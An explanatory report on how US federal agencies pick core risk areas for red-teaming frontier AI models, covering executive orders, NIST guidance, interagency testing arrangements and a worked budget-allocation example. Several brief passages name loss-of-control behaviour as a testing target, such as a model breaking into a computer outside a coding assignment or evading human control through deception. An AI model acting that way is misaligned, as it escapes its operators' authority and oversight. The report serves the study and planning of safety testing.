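# Choosing Core Risk Areas for AI Red Teaming Across the US Federal Government

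## What targeted red teaming is, and which federal bodies take part

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. Testers attack the system, often before its release, to find harmful capabilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour early enough to address them. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer-security firms borrowed it long before AI developers did. In the United States, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, red-team their own products, and federal agencies now test many of the same models.

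In targeted red teaming, an agency or company picks a few core risk areas, the kinds of harm it considers worth concentrated testing, and builds teams and tests for them. No one can test for every harm, because a single model answers questions on subjects as different as enzymes, tax law, industrial control systems and grief, and each kind of harm requires its own specialists and test material, and sometimes security clearances. Federal documents since 2023 have named from one to half a dozen core risk areas, and no two lists are quite the same.

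On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Federal documents have since used "super intelligence" for the technology others call AI.

### What a red team tests

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition's examples include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse. The definition is broad and covers at least three questions that need different tests.

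Red teams can test what a model is able to do when a skilled person pushes it as hard as possible. They can also test whether its safeguards hold when someone works at breaking them. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and checks on who holds an account. A third subject for testing is behaviour that nobody prompted. For example, a model on a routine coding job might break into a computer outside its assignment, with no malicious user involved. Loss of control is the usual term for an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators authorised, in ways they fail to stop or notice.

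A good result on one question does not answer the others. Order 14110 treated capability and safeguards as separate questions. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, even if the developer ships it with technical safeguards. A year later, Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, published as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also separated them. It called for guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities and, as a distinct topic, on testing whether mitigations work.

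The separation explains why government testers ask developers for versions of a model with the safeguards removed. If a model refuses to help with a step towards a weapon, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. An attacker who finds a way around the refusal, or who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), gets whatever help the model can give. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, its centre for testing frontier AI.

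Memorandum 25 went further for nuclear risks, directing the Department of Energy to test models both unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples that can improve performance at a chosen task. This kind of testing looks for the worst case, so its results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the released product. To assess that product, testers also have to attack its safeguards. The released version is probably better for studying unprompted behaviour, since removing the safeguards may change that behaviour.

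### Threat models and uplift

Before testing, a team needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, broadly how they would do it, and what the AI system would add. Without one, "biological risk" could mean a hostile state's weapons programme or a lone amateur, which would need quite different tests.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in Order 14110 includes three examples, each of which outlines a threat model. The first is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the test has to measure what non-experts can do. The second is automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws against a wide range of targets. The definition specifies no actor for this cyber example, so speed and reach matter regardless of who uses the model. In the third, the model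 itself is the threat because it evades human control through deception or obfuscation.

Testers usually express the AI system's contribution as uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook chapter adds little if the textbook is in every university library, though the transcript may alarm a reader. In a hypothetical test, a hundred volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory-planning exercise, fifty with a search engine and fifty with a search engine and the model. If ten succeed in the search-only group and twenty in the other, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The same result can also be described as a doubling of the success rate, which sounds worse. The figure would change again if the volunteers were trained chemists, or if the comparison group could use last year's model.

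Uplift fits the CBRN example best. It fits cyber less well once an AI system can carry out most of an intrusion by itself, because the useful measurement is then what the system achieves alone. It hardly applies to loss of control, since there is no person to uplift.

### What each federal body knows, and what it can compel

The agencies that have the knowledge needed for these tests differ widely in their powers, and those that know the most about weapons have little authority over the companies that build AI models.

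**CAISI** is the first point of contact for AI companies. It sits inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. CDO Magazine quotes his statement that "censorship and regulations" had long gone on under the guise of national security. By late November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older acronym remains more familiar. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI contributes skill in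 measurement and a working relationship with the companies, but it cannot order them to do anything. A House Science Committee (2026) draft dated 22 June would write a centre of this kind into statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, knows how real attackers break into networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The NSA has more authority over the security of the government's own national security systems than over anything private developers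 build.

The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons complex through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and a network of national laboratories. It is nearly irreplaceable for testing models on nuclear questions, because checking a model's answer about weapon design requires access to the correct answer, which is secret by law. The department therefore has a statutory basis for its role that CAISI lacks. Memorandum 25 directed it to recommend corrective steps after its tests, including any needed to protect restricted nuclear data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

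The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, but these bind only civilian federal agencies, not utilities or AI companies. Homeland Security also holds threat information on chemical and biological attacks, which Memorandum 25 directed the department to supply to other testers.

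The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has expertise in pathogens and laboratory practice, and its leverage is mainly over the researchers it funds. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical product off the market, but a general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily a medical product. Treasury specializes in banks and payment systems, but Order 14409 also gives it a role, with the NSA and CISA, in designing the framework under which developers offer AI models for review.

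Sector regulators, the agencies with legal authority over one field such as medicines, banking or electricity, have the strongest powers of the federal bodies involved, because they can inspect and penalise the firms they supervise. But those firms are hospitals, banks and grid operators, and seldom the company that trained the model. A sector risk management agency, by contrast, is a department that helps protect one infrastructure sector and may have no power to regulate it. Biden's Order 14110 on AI did not bind the independent regulatory agencies, a legal category that includes the Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because its definition of "agency" excluded them.

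Neither Memorandum 25 nor Order 14409 provides for anyone in government to demand an unreleased model. Order 14110 came closest. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results. Developers did not have to hand over the models themselves, and the requirement lapsed with the order. However, the government has been more coercive in practice than these texts suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing identifies no legal basis for this. Companies deciding whether to volunteer for government testing are presumably aware of the suspension.

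### How Memorandum 25 divided the work

Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, is the most detailed public attempt to match risk areas to agencies. It divided the areas by subject matter and secrecy.

Unclassified testing went to Commerce, acting through the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI then was. Biden's memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for developers and gave it cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", with room for other risks as appropriate. It excluded nuclear risk, which Energy was to lead. The institute had 180 days to attempt voluntary tests on at least two frontier models before their release, looking at whether they could:

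- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the building of other models able to do these things.

Unclassified safety testing was also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Those subjects have dropped out of the later lists.

Agencies that hold the relevant secrets were responsible for classified testing. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to build a capacity for rapid classified tests of offensive cyber capability. The Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, had the same deadline to seek a similar capacity for nuclear and radiological risks. This was to include automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models securely into its facilities. The department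 was to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. A report to the president was due each year after that.

No agency had such clear responsibility for classified testing related to chemical and biological weapons. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up a roadmap within 210 days, in consultation with Defense, and Energy was to set up a pilot project for classified tests. The roadmap had to cover how to keep the agencies' evaluations from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development". The drafters moved slowly because other governments could mistake secret research into how well AI can help make a pathogen for work on a weapon.

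Every agency that tested an AI system also had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the protection of classified information. If any agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would be the one to tell the developer, so a company would deal mostly with one office, however many agencies had tested its model. All testing required the companies' consent.

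### The TRAINS Taskforce and the developer agreements

The institute set up machinery for this within a month. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts with the institute in the chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members from outside Commerce were:

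- Defense, with the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- Energy, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, with CISA;
- Health and Human Services, through the NIH.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories, which include the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as well as centres better known for open science, such as Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley. The taskforce initially included neither Treasury nor any sector regulator. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies but did not name the new ones. Members contribute specialists and equipment, develop evaluation methods together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

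A taskforce of experts is of limited use without models to test, and access to closed commercial models comes through agreements with their developers. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, predate Memorandum 25, as FedScoop reported at the time. They let the institute evaluate models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Edwards (2026) notes in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit Secretary Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the taskforce.

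By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total is evidence of steady access but weak evidence about coverage, because it does not show how many evaluations dealt with biology or cyber, or how deep any of them went. The Congressional Research Service observes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include all frontier developers.

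CAISI does not need an agreement to test open-weight models. For example, it has assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. But when CAISI waits for the weights, it loses the chance to test before release, when a warning to the developer could still change what the public gets.

### What became of the documents

President Trump rescinded Order 14110 before most of this could happen. He did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Memorandum 25, which stemmed from Order 14110, remained in effect for another sixteen months.

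On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, but the new memorandum replaces very little of the old division of labour. It is not addressed to Commerce or Health and Human Services. It mainly concerns AI that the government buys and uses for national security, which should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It mentions red teaming once, as one of several things that agencies may do with willing companies to help secure the companies' technology. The public text contains no list of risk areas comparable to the one in Memorandum 25 and assigns no agency to test commercial models for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers.

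Such a list may exist without being public. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex within 90 days, and for standardised testing methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence within 120 days, at whatever classification level they require. Both deadlines had passed by early October 2026.

CAISI continues to operate, under the direction of the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, a White House policy paper dated 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). The Department of Energy's position is less clear. It has its own authority over nuclear secrets and may well still be testing, but the published instruction to test has lapsed, and Order 14409, which deals with cyber capability, did not renew it.

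The latest list is in the White House Accord of September 2026, a one-page document in which the heads of six technology companies commit to controls inside their own firms. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its wording, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* confirms that it is not legally enforceable.

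| Document | Areas it names | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; evasion of human control | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical weapons; system autonomy; nuclear and radiological risks | Rescinded 5 June 2026 |
| TRAINS Taskforce announcement, November 2024 | Radiological and nuclear security; chemical and biological security; cybersecurity; critical infrastructure; conventional military capabilities | Describes a working group; no power over developers |
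| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; new security vulnerabilities | Policy paper; does not bind developers |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | In force for agencies; voluntary for developers |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats; models that hack or access systems in unintended ways | Voluntary; not legally enforceable |

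Cyber is the only area in all six rows. Chemical and biological weapons appear in every row except Order 14409. Nuclear and radiological risks appear in every document through 2025 but in neither of the two from 2026. Loss of control was explicit in 2023 as evasion of human control and in 2024 as system autonomy. The next three lists omitted it, and the Accord brought it back in the narrower form of unintended hacking.

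Comparisons across the rows need some caution because the documents had different purposes. Order 14110 defined a class of models, the Accord describes what companies will monitor in-house, and the taskforce's list describes what a group of agencies planned to study together. Most of the lists are also open-ended, with phrases like "such as" or "and more", so a missing area may still get tested. Order 14409 is the exception because its threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so a model with alarming capabilities only in biology would not become a covered frontier model under it.

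## How an agency can get from a long list of harms to a short one

Federal orders and memoranda since 2023 have named risk areas with little public explanation of how their drafters chose them. An agency that wants a defensible list needs a procedure that outsiders can follow and dispute. A reasonable procedure is to collect candidate harms, write a threat model for each, score them, drop the areas where testing would change nothing, assign an owner to each remaining area, and set a date for reviewing the list. NIST has published guidance on the early steps. The later steps are closer to budgeting and determine how much testing each area gets.

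### Collecting the candidates

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in companion volume AI 600-1, already defines a long list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content.

| Risk in AI 600-1 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
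| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, and outputs that are too alike |
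| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, or unwarranted distrust |
| Information integrity | Cheaper misinformation and large-scale disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent |
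| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted third-party data and components |

NIST lists the twelve harms alphabetically, which is why weapons come first, and does not rank them. It suggests that organisations may want to match their resources to the severity and likelihood of each harm, but leaves them to weigh the harms themselves.

The list's one serious gap for choosing red-teaming areas is that it omits loss of control, even though Order 14110, which commissioned the document, had named evasion of human control nine months earlier. NIST included only risks that already had empirical evidence in mid-2024 and set aside speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. An agency using the list today has to add loss of control itself.

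Other sources can fill smaller gaps. The agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors have written their own AI risk assessments, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has reviewed. Reports of real misuse would also help. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, asks NIST to add a mechanism for reporting misuse after a model's release.

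*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts using a much longer catalogue, a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. How finely an agency divides its candidates affects which ones make the short list, because harm is more likely to occur somewhere in a broad category than in a narrow one. AI 600-1 treats all CBRN weapons as one risk and hacking as another, while the taxonomy puts weapons of every kind in the same group as cyberattacks. Both groupings are too broad for a testing programme, since a virologist cannot judge a model's answers about reactor physics. A better rule is to split a category until one threat model and one team of specialists can cover it.

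### Writing the threat models

NIST's most detailed advice on this step is in a draft, AI 800-1. The second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared in January 2025 and seems to be the latest. The public could comment on it until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidance is voluntary and rests partly on the now-defunct Order 14110 and Memorandum 25, and partly on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act.

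The draft is written for developers planning a single model, but an agency can apply its method to a whole class of models. NIST recommends three practices under the draft's first objective, which is to identify potential misuse risk.

The developer begins by forecasting what the model will be able to do, using "proxy models", existing models of similar capability. Widely deployed models give the best evidence, because people have already tried to misuse them. The developer should find out how common that misuse is, how useful the models have been for harmful tasks and whether their safeguards worked. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should prioritize testing the new model for that risk. If the forecast is uncertain, NIST suggests measuring capabilities more often during development.

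The developer then writes threat profiles, which is NIST's term for threat models. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. For consumer fraud, this might be a criminal group running telephone scams, which has to find victims, imitate a relative's voice, keep the conversation going and move the money. A model might help a lot with the conversation but very little with moving the money.

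One capability can call for several profiles. In NIST's example, a criminal organisation and a hostile state would use the automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. Developers should also record how they selected the profiles and why they consider the coverage adequate. An agency has even more reason to do this, because choosing what to test involves a good deal of judgement. CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, made this point after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Whoever organises a red-teaming exercise is predicting how a model will affect the world, and that prediction determines who joins the team, which scenarios they try and which harms they miss.

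Finally, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each profile. NIST asks for the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds beyond the tools malicious actors already have. The estimate should account for how many such actors there are, what they want, what physical obstacles they face and how well society could defend itself. NIST also recommends comparing earlier risk assessments with what the proxy models went on to do. This comparison would be one of the procedure's best checks on an agency, because it would show whether its alarming estimates came true.

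In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) urged NIST to use threat modelling as the main guide to red-teaming priorities, partly because the most realistic exercises are expensive. In these exercises, which they call adversary simulations, skilled teams pursue a malicious goal over a long period. RAND used 14 teams of three people for one on planning a biological attack. Ee and colleagues would reserve this method for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic, which an agency can identify only by working through the threat models first.

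AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidents, so it too omits loss of control. An agency that relied only on NIST's two publications would miss that risk. The same four-part format still works for loss of control if the AI system takes the place of the malicious actor.

### Six criteria for scoring

Severity is hard to put on a common scale. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale. They acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year.

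Reversibility deserves separate attention because it affects the value of testing before release. A bank can refund a customer and a software company can patch a flaw, so the authorities can learn from early incidents. When a harm cannot be undone, as with the spread of a contagious pathogen, the first incident could be a disaster, so the authorities have to learn from testing what they could otherwise learn from experience.

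An agency can start from police reports and insurance claims when it estimates the **likelihood** of fraud and ordinary cybercrime. There are no such records for an AI-assisted pandemic, so that estimate has to come from the threat model, which covers how many people would want to cause one, how many steps they would have to complete and how often they would fail. In its comments, the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, which is useful here because the likelihood of a context-dependent harm can't be estimated from the AI model alone.

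**Uplift over existing tools.** A severe and likely harm may have little to do with AI. NIST's AI 800-1 notes that malicious actors may have tools that serve them better than a model, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a model can tell them. In July 2024, NIST's AI 600-1 reported research finding that the language models of the time gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered.

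Uplift also varies with the person and the target. CSET points out that in cyber operations it depends on the attacker's expertise, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Testers can learn something about expertise and use by red-teaming the model alone, but little about the network. NIST has drafted separate guidance on measuring uplift.

One criterion is whether testing for a harm requires **knowledge that only government holds**. NIST warns that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack the experts to assess such risks. A federal team adds less by running a test that a university or company could run just as well, so even a very serious harm can score low on this criterion.

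An agency has good reason not to rely too heavily on whether government knows something about a harm that companies don't. A company may know enough to test for a harm and still have little reason to look hard, because the harm would fall on others. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who gave developers high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks. The researchers argue that competition gives developers reasons to neglect that responsibility. Government testers can provide an independent check even when they have no secret information.

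Some harms are hard to test validly. Success on a cheap benchmark may not carry over to realistic conditions, and the most realistic test may be too dangerous or unethical to run. NIST's examples are making a volatile substance and generating intimate images of real people without their consent. Testers can use harmless substitutes, which NIST says should be at least as easy as the real task, so that failure on the substitute suggests failure on the real task. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none.

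When a harm has no valid test, an agency has reason to fund research on one, and it should still keep track of the harm. In a passage of its general AI framework that Ee and colleagues quote, NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure. An agency could keep such harms on a second, public list.

Testers' time is better spent on harms where a result could change what someone does. A developer who learns that a model has a dangerous capability can retrain it, strengthen its safeguards or delay its release. An agency can warn the operators of vulnerable systems or tighten controls on materials. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, but a warning to defenders may still be useful.

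### Dropping areas, naming owners and setting a date

If an agency scores each harm out of five on every criterion, multiplying the scores for the essential criteria is safer than adding them. When there is no usable test, or nobody to act on the results, the value of testing now is close to zero, however severe the harm. Adding can hide this because a high score for severity can offset a zero for whether anyone could act.

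An agency can quickly drop several of the twelve risks because red teaming is not the best way to check them. A model's electricity use is a better guide to its environmental impact than red teaming is. Supply chain problems call for supplier audits. Copyright owners can check for themselves whether a model reproduces their work, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

Confabulation, bias and over-reliance are harder to dismiss, because testers can measure them and they can seriously harm people in a hospital or a bank. But how much damage they do depends heavily on where and how an organisation uses the model, which is an argument for testing them in that setting, perhaps under a sector regulator. Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are a current and severe harm that developers can act on. But there are legal and ethical limits on realistic tests, and much of the government's expertise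 lies with law enforcement.

These steps leave CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and perhaps large-scale disinformation, with loss of control added. The result is very similar to the lists that federal agencies have produced. The similarity is limited support for those lists, because the criterion about government knowledge favours weapons almost by definition. An agency that cared more about independence from developers, or about harms already happening, could apply the same steps and keep fraud or abusive images on the list.

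Each area that remains on the list then needs one office responsible for it. That office builds the tests, retains specialists and maintains their clearances, and makes sure worrying results reach someone who can respond. Memorandum 25 assigned such an office for nuclear testing but not for classified chemical and biological testing. Without a responsible office, an area can be on nearly every list and still get little testing.

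The list also needs a review date because its scores will become outdated. CSET describes a red-teaming exercise as capturing a model at one moment, and the same is true of any estimate of uplift. With a fixed date and rules for earlier revision, the agency has to check whether its reasons still hold.

### Dividing the testing time

Once an area is on the list, the agency still has to decide how much effort it gets. Suppose the budget is a fixed number of evaluator-weeks, each representing one tester working for one week. A simple formula gives the value of spending x of those weeks on an area:

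value = p · L · a · (1 − e^(−kx))

Here p is the chance that the harm occurs in a given year and L is the loss if it does, so p·L is the expected yearly loss. The factor a is the share of that loss that full testing could avert, which is small if the model contributes little to the harm or if nobody would act on the findings. The constant e is about 2.718, and k sets how fast testing finds problems.

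The part in brackets starts at zero and rises towards one, quickly at first and then more slowly. With k = 0.05, testers find half of what there is to find in about 14 weeks, 63 per cent in 20 weeks and 95 per cent in 60. This pattern is plausible because a new team finds the most obvious problems first, and each further one takes more work to find.

Because returns diminish, the agency should assign each week to the area where it adds the most. After x weeks in an area, the next one adds roughly p·L·a·k·e^(−kx). If another week of cyber testing would add more than the last week of biology testing, the agency gains by moving that week to cyber. It should stop when no such move helps, which happens when the next week would add the same in every area that gets any time.

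The following example uses invented numbers, with losses in arbitrary units. The agency has 60 evaluator-weeks, and k is 0.05 everywhere.

| Area (invented numbers) | p | L | a | Expected yearly loss, p·L | Most that testing could avert, p·L·a | Best split of 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | about 35 |
| Cyber | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | about 25 |
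| Consumer fraud | 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0 |

Roughly the first ten weeks go entirely to biology. By then testers have found the obvious problems, and another week of biology testing is worth no more than the first week of cyber testing. The remaining 50 weeks are split evenly between biology and cyber, which gives biology about 35 weeks in total and cyber about 25. Fraud gets no time, because even its first week would add only about half as much as another week of biology or cyber testing. It would get time only if the budget rose above about 86 weeks.

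Fraud causes almost as much expected loss as cyber in this example, but it ranks lower because red-teaming models could avert so little of the damage (a = 0.05). The case for a fraud programme might still be excellent, but the money would do more good in bank controls or policing than in red teaming.

The best split avoids a total expected loss of about 1.25 units. Giving each area 20 weeks avoids 1.07, and putting all 60 into biology avoids only 0.95, so focusing on the worst harm alone does worse than not prioritising at all. Another common approach is to divide effort in proportion to expected harm, which the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends, according to Saeri and colleagues' summary. That would give about 34 weeks to biology, 14 to cyber and 12 to fraud, and would avoid 1.16 units. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, but its main fault here is that it gives 12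 weeks to fraud, where testing can do little.

The formula treats testers as interchangeable, but a microbiologist can't spend her last ten weeks on malware analysis. It also assumes that work produces findings from the first day, when programmes first need time to build tests and obtain clearances. This start-up time favours a few large efforts over many small ones, and it is a large part of why the list of core areas has to be short.

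### How one probability can reorder the list

Suppose a second group of analysts accepts every number in the example except the yearly chance of the biological harm, which they put at 0.0005, a tenth of the original figure. The best split becomes about 9 weeks for biology, 45 for cyber and 7 for fraud (the figures add up to 61 because of rounding). Biology falls from first place to a distant second, and fraud gets 7 weeks where it previously got none.

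The two groups still agree on how bad an attack would be, how well the tests work and how much harm testing could avert. Their disagreement about one rare event, which has no track record, is alone enough to shift a programme's focus from biology to cyber. Agencies with the same test results can therefore draw up different lists without either being careless.

The agency can also use the formula to compare the two possible mistakes. If it plans for the higher probability and the lower one is right, it avoids 0.51 units of loss when it could have avoided 0.60. If it plans for the lower probability and the higher one is right, it avoids 0.92 units when it could have avoided 1.25. With these numbers, underestimating the biological risk leads to about four times as much avoidable loss as overestimating it.

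If an agency cannot decide between the two figures and gives them even odds, it should plan on their average, 0.00275, which leads to about 29 weeks for biology, 31 for cyber and none for fraud. Whichever figure is right, this split falls at most 0.05 units short of the best possible result, so it avoids most of the harm that could come from treating either figure as certain.

The other inputs deserve the same scrutiny. Because p and a are multiplied together, a tenfold error in a, how much testing could avert, would distort the split as much as a tenfold error in p, the probability. The speed of testing, k, can have little effect on the split but a large effect on the loss avoided. If biology's k were 0.01, a fifth of its earlier value, the best split would still be about 32 weeks for biology and 28 for cyber, but the loss avoided would fall from 1.25 units to 0.73. The agency might then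 do better to spend first on improving the biology tests.

### Do the scores give false precision?

The obvious objection is that figures like 0.005 look like measurements but are guesses. People forget where a guess came from once it is in a spreadsheet, and an official who wants a particular answer can adjust an input until the spreadsheet produces it. In 2024, SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, responded to the first draft of AI 800-1 by urging NIST to recognise how limited the methods for measuring and mapping misuse risk still were, and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST's second draft describes the field's approaches as nascent. CSET goes further and says that current red teaming of language models cannot produce quantifiable results about risk.

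The objection to single numbers is fair, since the difference between a harm scored 7.3 and one scored 7.1 is no basis for moving people or money. But an agency that refuses to estimate anything still has to divide its testers among harms, and that division implies estimates. An official who spends everything on cyber is acting as if the chance of a biological disaster, or the value of testing for it, were very low. Writing that assumption down at least lets others challenge it.

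Ranges are more useful than single figures because they show which disagreements are worth resolving. In the invented example, fraud gets no time at any probability from 0.5 to 1, so the experts don't need to meet about that figure. But biology gets the largest share if its yearly probability is above 0.003, and fraud starts to get time if biology's probability falls below about 0.0014. The experts don't have to agree on an exact value for biology, only say whether they think it is above or below 0.003, and why.

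In structured expert judgement, the organisers put the same precisely worded questions to many specialists separately, collect their numerical estimates and reasons, and combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance. In the Delphi method, participants then see each other's answers and reasons anonymously and may revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop the most senior participant from deciding the outcome.

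Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of this kind between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures to reduce the risk.

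Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, the two highest figures fell to about 12 per cent, and every risk stayed at or above 5 per cent.

These results are of limited use for ranking the risks. The top five all averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, so their order means little. The order also changed with the question. The risk of over-reliance on AI and unsafe use was twentieth by severity, but eighth when the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks.

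The size of the probabilities is also open to doubt. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a known record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. People who agree to take part in a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers report that their figures are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a reasonable standard for such uncertain questions, but it allows a tenfold difference, which was enough to reverse the ranking of biology and cyber in the example.

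The study is more useful for showing where the experts disagree. They gave fairly similar estimates of typical harm but disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals. An agency could use these disagreements to decide where to commission better evidence.

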